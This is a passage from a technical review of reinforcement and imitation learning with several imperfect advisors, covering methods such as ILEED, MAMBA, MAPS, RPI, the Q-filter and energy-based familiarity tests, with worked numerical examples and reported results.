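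For the other human dataset, Beliaev and colleagues took king-and-pawn endings from about ten million online chess games and divided the players into five groups by rating. ILEED had no access to the ratings, but its expertise estimates rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest. The top two groups differed by only 0.0001. These results suggest that imitation data can be used to rank people by overall skill, but the experiment does not test whether a model can find positions that a given player handles badly.

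It is unclear why state-dependence didn't help on human data. Better operators may have been better at every stage of the task, or six people may have provided too little data to estimate where each was strong. A single kind of chess ending may also require similar skills throughout.

The remaining experiment placed three grid tasks in a row: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava and reaching a square in an empty room. Each of three simulated demonstrators always followed a trained policy in one task, and in the other two followed it with a set probability and otherwise acted at random. The table shows average rewards, with a dash where the researchers did not report a result.

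| Competence outside own skill | Best demonstrator | Behavioral cloning | ILEED, one level per demonstrator | ILEED, level varies by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | – | – | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | – | – | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When demonstrators were 1% competent outside their skill, state-dependence accounted for most of the improvement. Each demonstrator was good at one task in three, so a single expertise level per person would make all three look about equally mediocre, leaving the learner little reason to prefer any of them. A version given the state but not the demonstrator's identity did no better than behavioral cloning. When demonstrators were half-competent outside their skill, ILEED did slightly worse than the best of them.

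The design suited the model because competence changed at the boundaries between three visibly different rooms, each room had exactly one expert, and the other demonstrators' errors were random. Even so, the learned policy did well in only two of the three rooms, and most of its failures were at unlocking the door. Beliaev and colleagues also say they have not yet compared the estimated expertise levels with the true ones in tasks where expertise depends on the state.

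### Successors that allow for systematic errors

Random choice describes many mistakes poorly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) replaced it with a model that also includes bias, in a method called IRLEED. Each demonstrator pursues a perceived reward, which is the shared true reward plus a personal bias, and has a precision that controls how random their actions are. The bias can differ between states, so a demonstrator can be systematically wrong in some and right in others. IRLEED estimates the shared reward, the biases and the precisions together, then looks for the policy that earns the most shared reward.

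Beliaev and Pedarsani tested this on simulated control tasks with three demonstrators, each with randomly generated biases. On a spacecraft-landing task with biased and imprecise demonstrators, where neither method could practice in the environment, IRLEED earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's reward and ILEED earned 0.84 times. With precise but biased demonstrators, the figures were 1.14 and 0.85. On a pole-balancing task with the same kind of demonstrators, the two methods tied at 1.05.

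IRLEED has an identification problem because only the sum of the shared reward and the personal bias affects what a demonstrator does. If the learner adds something to the shared reward and subtracts it from every bias, its predictions stay the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into the shared reward. This works well when each demonstrator has a different bias, as in their simulations. But if they all made the same mistake, the learner would treat it as part of the task.

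Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present LEOS-IL in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that every demonstrator's data mixes actions from one optimal policy and one worse policy, in proportions that differ from person to person. The learner trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, and uses these predictions to score how likely the pair is to be optimal. It estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, updates the scores with the new skill levels, and repeats. The learner then practices in the environment, using the scores as its reward and continuing to update them.

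Like the doctors' agreement rates, this procedure can produce a solution in which the good and bad policies are swapped. Pan and colleagues correct this by asking an expert to check five state-action pairs, and report that one check works about as well. So few checks are enough because the only remaining question is which of the two policies is the good one.

The method was tested on simulated robots with six demonstrators whose skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The worse policy came from an earlier stage of the training that produced the good one, so its mistakes were not random.

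| Robot | Behavioral cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| Half cheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker | 308 | 440 | 3,959 |

ILEED scored about as low as plain cloning. Pan and colleagues say this is because ILEED is sensitive to the quality of the state vectors, needs demonstrators to cover all states, and does not practice in the environment, which leaves it unprepared for states the demonstrators never reached. The comparison therefore mixes two advantages of LEOS-IL, a better model of mistakes and access to the environment.

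LEOS-IL also gives up ILEED's distinguishing feature, state-dependent expertise. It assigns each demonstrator one skill level for the whole task and gives an action in a given state the same score whoever took it. It can learn that an action is bad, but it cannot represent one demonstrator who is expert with dishes and another who is expert with a vacuum cleaner. It also needs demonstrators who differ in skill. When all six had skill levels between 0.05 and 0.15, the initial scores were too high, and 21% to 57% of the state-action pairs they marked as optimal were not. Practice in the environment corrected most of these errors.

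### When advisors agree and are wrong

All of these methods learn from differences between advisors and treat agreement as evidence of skill. This fails when advisors share mistakes. If a third demonstrator on the six-square floor also always moves down in square B, one recording from each of the three has a joint probability of ¼ if "down" is optimal and ¹⁄₁₆ if "right" is optimal. Under a mixed policy that favors "down" two to one, the probability is only about 0.15. From this square alone, ILEED would learn the detour and assign the one correct demonstrator an expertise level near 0. In the experiment with three rooms, two unskilled demonstrators outnumbered the expert everywhere, but they acted at random, so they did not outvote her.

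If three advisors each choose correctly between two actions 80% of the time, their unanimous choice is right 98.5% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

Advisors that are language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another. Both rates were roughly double the baseline or higher. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing weak advisors with strong ones does not eliminate shared errors.

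*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, a test that treated every judge's vote as independent found a significant winner, while a test that allowed for correlated votes on the same question did not. Panels that mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones provided the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. The paper also proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors. Identifying these judges requires questions with known answers, which an agent without a reward usually lacks.

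Shared errors are also likely when the task changes after the advisors have learned it. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) placed four expert teachers in a grid world whose goal moved. The methods for combining advice that produced the most agreement among teachers succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% for picking a teacher at random. They explain that weighting votes by confidence amplified outdated expertise, because teachers stayed confident about the goal's old location. Disagreement correlated only weakly with better performance (0.277, or about 8% of the variation). An agent could treat disagreement as a hint that conditions have changed, but it could not tell from this which teacher is now right.

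## Comparing the advisor's value with the alternatives in each state

An agent that receives a reward can judge advisors by following each one's advice and recording the reward that results. Accuracy C and ILEED's expertise levels describe how closely an advisor's choices match the optimal policy, but not how much reward her mistakes lose. An advisor's value in a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows her from that state until the end of the episode. By this measure, an advisor who makes many minor mistakes can be better than one who makes a single disastrous mistake.

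### When 90% accuracy is worse than 70%

Suppose a path of ten squares leads to a goal. Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and falling off a cliff subtracts 100 and ends the episode. One advisor is right in nine of the ten squares, but in square 6, at the edge of the cliff, she recommends walking off it. The other is right in only seven. In squares 2, 4 and 8, she recommends a detour that takes two extra moves and rejoins the path at the next square.

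| Square | Value of the 90% advisor | Value of the 70% advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −106 | 84 |
| 2 | −105 | 85 |
| 6 (cliff edge) | −101 | 93 |
| 7 | 96 | 94 |
| 9 | 98 | 98 |

An agent that follows the 90% advisor from the start always falls off the cliff, while one that follows the 70% advisor reaches the goal in 16 moves and earns 84. Past the cliff, the 90% advisor is the better guide because she steers the agent away from the detour in square 8.

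In square 1, both advisors recommend the same correct move, but their values differ by 190 points because of what the 90% advisor would recommend five squares later.

### Max-following and max-aggregation

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, studied how to combine several imperfect advisors, which they call oracles. Their starting point is the highest value that any single advisor has in each state:

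f(s) = the largest of V¹(s), V²(s), …, Vᴷ(s)

In each state, the max-following policy takes the action recommended by the advisor with the highest value there. On the cliff path, it follows the 70% advisor through square 6 and the 90% advisor from square 7. It takes 14 moves and earns 86, more than either advisor earns alone.

Max-following never does worse than the best advisor in any state. In each state, the agent takes the action of the advisor with the highest value there. If it kept following that advisor, it would earn exactly her value on average. It switches only when another advisor has a higher value in the new state, so on average switching cannot reduce its total.

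An agent that max-follows, meaning that in each state it follows the advisor with the highest value there, can do much better than the best single advisor. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a branching path on which one advisor always goes left and the other always goes right. Each earns ½ alone. An agent that switches between them once earns ¾, and one that switches twice earns the maximum of 1. An agent that compared the advisors only at the start would find them tied and have no reason to switch. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap has no upper limit. In its example, an advisor who always goes right and one who always goes left each earn at most 2 points, however long the episode lasts. An agent that max-follows them moves back and forth and earns a point at every step, or 100 points in 100 steps.

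Max-following has a weakness when one advisor is the best in every state, because it then copies her, mistakes included. Max-aggregation corrects this by looking one step ahead. It considers every action, including those that no advisor recommends, and picks the one that maximizes

reward for the action + expected f(next state)

In square 2 of the cliff path, the correct move gives a reward of −1 and leads to square 3, where f is 88, for a total of 87. The detour is worth 85, so max-aggregation takes the correct move, even though the 70% advisor recommends the detour and the 90% advisor's value there is −105. It makes the correct move in every square and earns 90, the maximum possible.

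An action's advantage is the amount by which its total exceeds f in the current state. The advantages along the agent's path add up to its gain over f at the start. On the cliff path, the correct moves in squares 2, 4 and 6 each have an advantage of 2 and the others have 0, which adds up to the 6-point difference between 84 and 90.

Max-aggregation isn't always better than max-following. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, f, the value of staying with one advisor to the end, is 0.7 on the left of a fork and 0.75 on the right, so max-aggregation goes right and earns 0.75. Max-following happens to go left and then switch advisors twice, which earns more. Swapping some of the rewards reverses the result. The value f doesn't include what an agent could gain by switching advisors later.

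Neither max-following nor max-aggregation is guaranteed to be close to optimal. In another of Hussing and colleagues' examples, going left and then up leads to a reward of 1 per step. The three advisors always go left, always go up and always go right. In the starting state, the first two have zero value and the third has a tiny positive value, so max-following goes right and collects almost no reward. Max-aggregation would find the route, because the "up" advisor's value is high after one step left. It would fail if the route required several switches between advisors before any one advisor's value rose.

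Hussing and colleagues argue that max-following is a realistic target. They cite a proof that, under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, finding the optimal policy can be computationally infeasible even for an agent that can estimate values well, while competing with max-following is feasible.

### How MAMBA learns

The agent usually doesn't know the advisors' values, so Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, has to estimate them. It assumes that an advisor can take over in the middle of an episode, but it doesn't need to see which actions she chooses. Each round has four steps:

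1. The agent picks a random moment and a random advisor. It acts on its own policy until that moment, and then the advisor finishes the episode.
2. The agent uses the rewards the advisor earned to update its estimate of her value, usually with a neural network.
3. The agent plays a full episode alone and calculates the advantage of each action it took, using the highest estimated advisor value in each state as f.
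4. The agent makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Letting the agent play the first part of the episode produces estimates for the states the agent itself reaches, which an advisor who started every episode might never visit.

A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how far the agent looks ahead. At λ = 0, it learns to improve on the advisors by one step, as in max-aggregation. At λ = 1, it optimizes its own total reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In between, it adds up the advantages of later steps with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per step. On a pole-balancing task with one advisor, λ = 0 learned faster than reinforcement learning alone but didn't reach the best score. The agent reached a higher score with λ = 0.9 and did worst with λ = 0.5.

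MAMBA's guarantee applies to the best policy that the agent finds in N rounds. Its expected return is at least

f(start) + Δ − ε − O(β + √(ν/N))

Here Δ is the gain from looking one step ahead, which is never negative. ε is the loss if the agent's network cannot represent the max-aggregation policy, and is 0 otherwise. β and ν are the bias and variance of the updates in step 4. The guarantee also requires a learning algorithm whose errors grow no faster than β and ν allow.

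More rounds reduce the effect of variance but not of bias. Bias comes mainly from errors in the estimated advisor values, and because f is a maximum over all advisors, the agent has to estimate every advisor's value well. The guarantee is only relative to the advisors, so if they are all poor in some state, f is low there. Cheng and colleagues add that the advisors must show some meaningful behavior, since purely random ones give the agent little to improve on.

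MAMBA was tested on four simulated control tasks, with partly trained networks as advisors. The best advisor scored 87 on pole balancing and the worst scored 9. On a running task, the best scored 1,726 and the worst 1,395. MAMBA outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that learned only from the best advisor. Adding weaker advisors to the best one sped up learning further, which suggests that they were useful in some states despite their lower overall scores. The benefit shrank on the more complex tasks, where the agent had to estimate up to eight value functions from the same number of episodes.

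### How wrong the estimates can be

Small errors in the estimated values can have large effects. Hussing and colleagues describe a case in which max-following would earn almost 1 point per step, but an agent whose estimates are slightly off chooses the wrong advisor at the start and earns nothing. The advisors' values in that state are nearly equal, and the benefit of choosing correctly appears only after later switches.

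Although such small errors can eliminate everything the agent would gain by switching advisors, they can't make it much worse than its best advisor. Hussing and colleagues prove that a policy that follows an advisor whose value is close to the highest in each state gets about as much reward as the best single advisor, or more.

Their own algorithm, MaxIteration, builds a max-following policy one step at a time. It estimates the advisors' values in the starting states and chooses whom to follow there. It then takes that step, estimates the values in the states it reaches, and continues to the end of the episode. It needs accurate estimates only in the states its own policy reaches, but doubling the episode length requires the average squared error to be 16 times smaller.

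They tested a faster version on a simulated robot arm. Each pair of advisors had learned related tasks, such as putting a box in a bin and pushing a plate. The new task combined parts of both, such as pushing the box. MaxIteration always did at least as well as the better advisor and sometimes completed tasks that neither could. In other cases it earned more reward without completing the task. With the same amount of data, it improved more than an agent that continued to train the better advisor, though they expect that agent to overtake it with much more data.

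### Choosing which advisor to try

MAMBA spends as many episodes on a hopeless advisor as on a promising one. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, introduced MAPS, which chooses the advisor in step 1 according to the state in which the agent hands over. In a task with few states, it picks the advisor with the highest

estimated value + √(2H² ln(2/δ) / n)

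H is the length of an episode, n is the number of times the advisor has taken over in that state, and δ is a small allowed probability of error. The added term is large for advisors the agent has rarely tried. If H is 10 and δ is 0.1, an advisor with an estimated value of 6 after 100 trials scores 8.4, while one with an estimate of 3 after four trials scores 15.2, so the agent tries the second advisor next. In larger tasks, MAPS trains several value networks per advisor and uses their disagreement as the added term.

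Liu and colleagues derived upper bounds on how many visits to a state the agent needs to identify the best advisor there. For MAPS, the main term is about K times smaller than for random selection, where K is the number of advisors. The reduction should be greatest when most advisors are clearly worse than the best one, because the agent can quickly stop trying them. Both bounds quadruple when the difference between advisors' values halves. They apply to one state at a time, so an agent that shared no evidence between states would need to make these visits in each one.

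MAPS outperformed MAMBA, ordinary reinforcement learning and the best advisor on three of four simulated control tasks, each with three advisors. The exception was a walking task, where Liu and colleagues suspect that the advisors were so good, and the stored experience so limited, that the value estimates were inaccurate in the states the agent met early on. On a running task, MAPS soon chose the good advisor more often than the mediocre and bad ones, while MAMBA kept choosing all three about equally often. This shows that MAPS can recognize a better advisor, but not that it can recognize one that is better only in certain states.

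In a second version, MAPS-SE, the agent also chooses when to hand over. It acts until it reaches a state where its uncertainty about the most promising advisor's value exceeds a threshold. MAPS-SE did better than MAPS on the running task, but the threshold needed careful tuning. If it is too high, the agent never hands over and learns nothing about its advisors, and if it is too low, the agent hands over almost immediately.

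### When the learner is better than every advisor

Max-following always follows some advisor, even in states where the agent already does better on its own. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) presents robust policy improvement (RPI), an algorithm that adds the agent's current policy to the list of advisors and includes its value in f.

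To choose who finishes an episode, RPI adds the uncertainty in each advisor's estimated value to that estimate, but subtracts the uncertainty in the agent's estimated value from the agent's estimate. For example, if an advisor's estimate is 50 ± 10 and the agent's is 58 ± 5, RPI compares 60 with 53 and hands over to the advisor, even though the agent's estimate is higher. If more data narrows the estimates to 50 ± 2 and 58 ± 2, RPI compares 52 with 56 and the agent continues alone. This rule serves a similar purpose to self-confidence in LUNAA, but it depends on the rewards expected in that state rather than elapsed time.

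RPI applies a different rule when it calculates advantages. If the candidate with the highest estimated value has an uncertainty above 0.5, the agent uses the estimated value of its own policy instead. It therefore learns by ordinary reinforcement learning in states where its estimates of the advisors' values are too uncertain.

RPI earned the highest score on all eight simulated tasks, ahead of MAMBA, MAPS and ordinary reinforcement learning. Each task had three advisors, saved at different points of training so that they would be good in different states. On a pole-balancing task, RPI scored 645 with all three advisors and less than 600 with any one of them. This is some evidence, from a single task, that RPI combined their strengths. A version of RPI that compared average value estimates and ignored uncertainty did worse on every task, by 40% overall. On a pendulum task, the agent imitated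 its advisors at first and relied more on its own policy as that policy improved.

### The Q-filter

With a single advisor, the agent only has to decide in which states to imitate her. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, introduced a rule for this called the Q-filter. Their agent has two networks. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the reward expected from taking action a once and then following the actor. The agent trains the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. It also trains the actor to copy a demonstrated action, but only if

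Q(s, demonstrated action) > Q(s, actor's action)

This comparison covers one action at a time, so it can handle the demonstrator on the six-square floor who correctly goes right in A but wrongly goes left in B, a case where DRoP fails. Suppose the critic's estimates are accurate. If the actor currently goes down in A, the estimated value is 7.3 for its move and 9 for the demonstrated move, so the actor copies the demonstrator. In B, the estimated value is 8.1 for the demonstrated move and 10 for the actor's move to the right, so the actor ignores the demonstration.

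Nair and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality. In a task of sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. In a task of stacking three blocks, with a reward only for a complete stack, their agent succeeded 99% of the time. An agent that only copied the demonstrations succeeded 1% of the time, and one that used reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. These figures reflect the whole method. When the researchers removed only the Q-filter, the agent learned to stack three blocks more slowly, but results on longer tasks were mixed. The researchers suggest that bad demonstrations mattered less on the longer tasks because those tasks gave more frequent rewards. The tests without the Q-filter had only one or two runs per method.

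### When the critic is wrong

The Q-filter depends on its critic, which is least reliable in states that are unfamiliar to the agent. Suppose that a demonstrated action is worth 8 in a rarely visited state and that ten alternatives are each worth 5. If the critic's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5, its highest rating among the alternatives will average about 12.7. The actor favors the action with the highest rating, so it will tend to choose an overrated one, causing the filter to discard the good demonstration. The critic corrects the mistake once the agent has tried the overrated action enough times, but this takes a long time in a rarely visited state. The agent is therefore most likely to reject good advice in the states where it has the least experience and most needs advice.

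Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019) found this problem in practice when they used hand-written controllers as advisors for three simulated robot-arm tasks in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*. One controller completed every test and another completed only 21% of them. With the original Q-filter, the share of actions that the agent copied started low and settled between 30% and 50%, regardless of how good the advisor was. They attribute this to the actor quickly learning to exploit errors in the critic, and to the robot acting so often that one action changes little, so the critic has to compare two almost equal numbers.

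To solve this, they trained a separate network on the advisor's own results and kept it fixed. The agent compared this network's estimate of the advisor's value with the value of its own policy. With this change, the agent copied most of the perfect controller's actions and fewer of the other advisors', and it copied less as it improved. It succeeded considerably more often than the original agent at picking up and placing a block, and about equally often on the other two tasks.

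The change brings back DRoP's problem of discarding good advice because of the advisor's later mistakes, since the two values are now for two futures instead of two actions. Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which actions in a sequence account for the difference in value.

Other researchers have found the filter's yes-or-no decision too abrupt. *SCAPE* (2021), a method for teaching robots how stiffly to move, uses the Q-filter but notes that it tends to make training oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the Q-filter always performed worse than gradually reducing the weight on imitation. The paper suggests that the critic's early mistakes weakened the guidance. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so the agent stops copying a demonstration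 only when its own action looks clearly better. With a margin of 10%, an agent that rates its own action at 10 still copies any demonstrated action rated above 9. The margin keeps the agent from rejecting good advice because of small errors in the critic, but the agent also follows slightly bad advice for longer.

### Letting the critic choose the next action

The critic can choose the agent's actions as well as what it imitates. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent first trains an advisor policy to copy expert demonstrations, then keeps it fixed while a second policy learns from rewards. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value. If the critic overrates the learner's action, the agent tries it and gets evidence that can correct the estimate, but the agent might never try an advisor's action that the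 critic underrates.

A variant addresses this by choosing between the two actions with Boltzmann exploration. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a way to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. If the two actions are rated 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the agent takes the lower-rated one 27% of the time.

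*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) applies a similar comparison to robots that a person corrects during training. The robot stores its own actions and the person's corrections together, without labels. For each stored state, it compares the stored action with the one its current policy would take, and trains the policy toward whichever has the higher Q-value. As the policy improves, its own actions more often have the higher Q-value, and the old corrections lose their influence.

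Two changes may make the comparison more reliable. First, the critic rates short sequences of actions, which probably differ more in their consequences than single actions do. Second, it learns from the total reward that followed each sequence rather than from its own estimates of later states, but this means a good correction gets a low rating if the robot later fails for another reason.

On a real robot that had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a port, Wang and Wang's method reached 99% success after 30 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also uses human corrections, took about five hours to reach 100%. In two simulated assembly tasks, Wang and Wang's method took about 20 minutes and HIL-SERL took more than three hours, although they started the clock later for their own method than for HIL-SERL.

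These results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing between the person and the policy in each state. A simpler version that rated single actions reached 96% on the real robot in an hour. Wang and Wang planned, but did not report, tests that would separate the effect of the choice rule from that of the new critic. They warn that a noisy critic can select the wrong action early in training, so they average several critics to reduce this risk. Averaging reduces random errors, but critics that all learn from the same few visits to a state may make the same mistake.

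## Advisors who are expert in familiar situations and unreliable in new ones

An agent that compares an advisor's value with the alternatives has to visit a state several times before it can judge her in that state. A familiarity test can work on the first visit because it estimates whether the advisor has experience with similar states. The agent follows her only if she appears to have that experience. This suits an advisor who is reliable only in familiar states, such as one who is right 95% of the time there and 20% of the time in new ones.

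### Four cases

A state can be familiar or new to the agent, and familiar or new to the advisor.

| | Familiar to the advisor | New to the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the agent | Compare the two and follow whichever earns more reward | Follow its own policy |
| New to the agent | Follow the advisor | Rely on neither: take a safe action, stop, or ask someone else |

On his first day of lessons, a driving pupil should do what his instructor says on a dry street, because it is new to him but familiar to her. If he learned to drive on frozen farm tracks and she has never driven on ice, he should trust his own judgment when the road freezes. If neither of them has driven on ice, he should pull over.

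An agent can use its visit counts and self-confidence to judge whether a state is familiar to it, but not whether the state is familiar to its advisor. Value comparisons work best in states the agent knows, where it has collected rewards to compare, so a test of the advisor's familiarity helps most in states that are new to the agent.

The table assumes that advisors are competent in states familiar to them. An advisor who has practiced the same mistake for years is an exception, and no test of familiarity will detect the mistake.

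### Measuring what is familiar to the advisor

Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a familiarity test for advisors that are neural networks. The advisor has learned one task and the agent is learning a related one. A state that occurs in both tasks has the same rewards and transitions in each, but the two tasks start episodes in different states, so the agent reaches some states that the advisor never encountered.

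The test uses the advisor's logits, the raw numbers that its network produces for each action before converting them to probabilities. If the logits in state s are f₁ to f_K, the energy score is

score(s) = T × ln(e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_K/T))

T is a temperature, and at T = 1 the score is usually close to the largest logit. The free energy of a state is the negative of this score, so a state familiar to the advisor has a low free energy and a high score. The paper sometimes shortens "energy score" to "energy", so it calls familiar states "high-energy".

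The score can differ between states in which the advisor seems equally confident. If the logits for four actions are 9, 5, 5 and 5 in one state and 4, 0, 0 and 0 in another, the advisor gives the first action a probability of 95% in both, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The score also depends on their size, so it is 9.05 in the first state and 4.05 in the second.

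At each step of training on the new task, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the advisor's network on the current state and calculates the score.
2. It compares the score with a threshold, which is the q-quantile of the scores in the states the advisor visited during its own training. With q = 0.5, the threshold is the median, and with q = 0.2, a fifth of those states fall below it.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent takes the advisor's action with a probability that falls in a straight line, usually to zero halfway through training. Otherwise it acts on its own policy.
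4. It learns from the reward, whoever chose the action. Its learning algorithm expects actions from its own policy, so it weights each of the advisor's actions by the probability that it would have chosen that action itself, divided by the probability that the advisor would.

The score reflects familiarity because training on a state tends to raise it. When a network takes action a and learns from the result, its score in that state changes in proportion to

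A × (p_a − (p₁² + … + p_K²))

Here p₁ to p_K are the action probabilities, and A is how much better action a is than the policy's average. Suppose a nearly trained network gives the best of four actions a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The squared probabilities add up to 0.52, so taking the best action multiplies A by 0.7 − 0.52 = 0.18, and the score rises if A is positive. Early in training, when the best action may have a probability of only 0.1, the same update can lower the score. The argument therefore depends on the advisor having almost finished learning.

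It also covers only the states that the advisor visited. To keep scores low elsewhere, Deng and colleagues added a term to the advisor's training that penalizes low scores in its recent states and high scores in states collected by random play in the new task. This requires data from the new task, which might not be available in practice. In one test environment, they used random observations from the whole domain instead, and the agent learned about as well.

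### Tests in grid worlds and a kitchen

Deng and colleagues first used a grid of four connected rooms. In one task, the advisor had learned to reach goals in the upper left room, while the agent's goal could be there or in the lower right room. In the other, the advisor had learned to navigate without doors, and the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. The advisor's directions were unreliable until the agent had the key and useful afterwards, although the advisor had never seen a door. The energy score was higher for states after the agent had found the key than for states before. A count of the advisor's visits to those exact states would be zero in both cases.

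They compared their method with five alternatives: learning alone, following advice with the same decay in all states, taking advice only early in each episode (JumpStart RL), learning partly by imitating the advisor with a weight that fades (Kickstarting), and continuing to train a copy of the advisor's network. The table shows the gain over learning alone on the task with two possible goal rooms, averaged over ten runs, for advisors with different levels of skill in their own task.

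| Advisor's skill | Advice in familiar states only (q = 0.5) | Advice in all states | Advice early in episodes | Fading imitation | Copied network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 46.1% | 6.1% | −3.2% | 17.5% | −32.2% |
| 70% | 31.2% | 17.0% | 24.8% | 14.2% | −104.3% |
| 45% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 15.9% | 21.5% | −80.6% |
| 15% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 22.9% | −110.5% |

With the best advisor, the familiarity test made advice more than seven times as useful. With the two weakest, it made almost no difference, probably because they were not much better in familiar states than in new ones. When advisors gave advice in all states, the best advisor's advice was the least useful. An expert in one task will confidently lead the agent to the wrong room, whereas a half-trained advisor still acts partly at random. Results were nearly the same for any q from 0.2 to 0.7.

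The next experiments used a single-player version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, whose simplest layout has about two trillion states. The advisor knew one or two soup recipes, and the agent had to cook two or three, including at least one that the advisor had never made. Giving advice only in familiar states produced the best learning curves in all of these experiments. One version also changed which ingredients the kitchen contained, which lowered the scores even for recipes that the advisor knew. The advisor would have given almost no advice at q = 0.5, so this version used q = 0.2. A large change therefore makes the familiarity test too cautious, and someone has to notice and lower q.

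The method also requires the state to include whatever makes the task different. If a goal moves and the agent's observations don't include its position, the advisor will score the old route as familiar and keep recommending it. The test also requires access to the advisor's network, so it doesn't work for human advisors.

### Checking whether old expectations still hold

A change that is invisible in the state can still show up in the rewards. Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, used rewards to decide where an advisor's knowledge still applies. Their method keeps two estimates of the value of following the advisor from each state. The first comes from the advisor's old task and stays fixed. The second starts as a copy and changes with the rewards in the new task. The advisor gives advice only if

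|new estimate − old estimate| ≤ ε

Suppose the old estimate for a state is 0.8. Without the key, the agent rarely reaches the goal from there, and the new estimate might fall to 0.1. The gap is 0.7, so at ε = 0.1 the advisor gives no advice. Once the door is open, the new estimate might be 0.75, a gap of 0.05, so the advisor gives advice. The rule ignores the direction of the gap, so it also blocks advice when the advisor's actions work better than expected.

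The new estimate is unreliable until it has enough data, so the advisor gives no advice during a burn-in period. After that, the probability of giving advice shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In a four-room grid with a locked door, the agent that filtered advice earned 66% more reward than one that learned alone. An agent with the same decay but no filter earned 48% more, and one that always followed the advisor learned nothing useful. When the tasks differed more, the filtered agent still gained modestly, but the unfiltered one did much worse than before.

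Campbell and colleagues also used an advisor trained on the Atari game *Air Raid* to teach ten other games, with four runs for each. Filtered advice improved the score in nine games and unfiltered advice in seven. The median gain was slightly lower with the filter (4.6% compared with 5.4%), but the worst result was much better (−10% compared with −48%), which suggests that the filter mainly prevents harm. The comparison somewhat favors the filter because the researchers tried up to three values of ε and reported the best.

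Deng and colleagues, whose team included Campbell, later tested this filter in two grid tasks of their own. The gap between the estimates did not reliably separate useful from harmful advice until the agent was more than halfway through training, and by then it had already learned the task. With a longer burn-in, about half of the settings they tried beat learning alone. They also reproduced the original gain using ε = 0.9, and found that unfiltered advice with the same fast decay helped too. When the total reward is at most 1, a gap larger than 0.9 should be rare, so the filter probably let nearly all advice through at this setting, and much of the gain would then come from the decay.

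The value gap depends on what happened after the agent visited similar states, so it is least reliable in states new to the agent. The energy score is available on the first visit to a state, but it can't detect a change that leaves the state looking the same. The agent could rely on the energy score early on and the value gap later.

### What a familiarity test is worth

Suppose again that the advisor is right 95% of the time in familiar states and 20% of the time in new ones, and that she knows 90% of the states the agent visits. On its own, the agent is right 60% of the time in both kinds of state. With a perfect test for new states, the agent would follow her in every familiar state and act alone in every new one. A more realistic test might miss 20% of the new states and wrongly flag 5% of the familiar ones as new.

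| Rule | Accuracy in states familiar to the advisor | Accuracy in states new to the advisor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the advisor | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always follow the advisor | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Perfect familiarity test | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Realistic familiarity test | 93.3% | 52% | 89.1% |

The overall figure hardly changes, because only one state in ten is new to the advisor. In the new states, accuracy rises from 20% to 52% with the realistic test and to 60% with the perfect one. Reporting only average performance could easily hide this improvement.

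False alarms are expensive for the same reason. If the test detects a share d of the new states and wrongly flags a share f of the familiar ones, it changes the overall accuracy by

0.1 × d × (0.60 − 0.20) − 0.9 × f × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.04d − 0.315f

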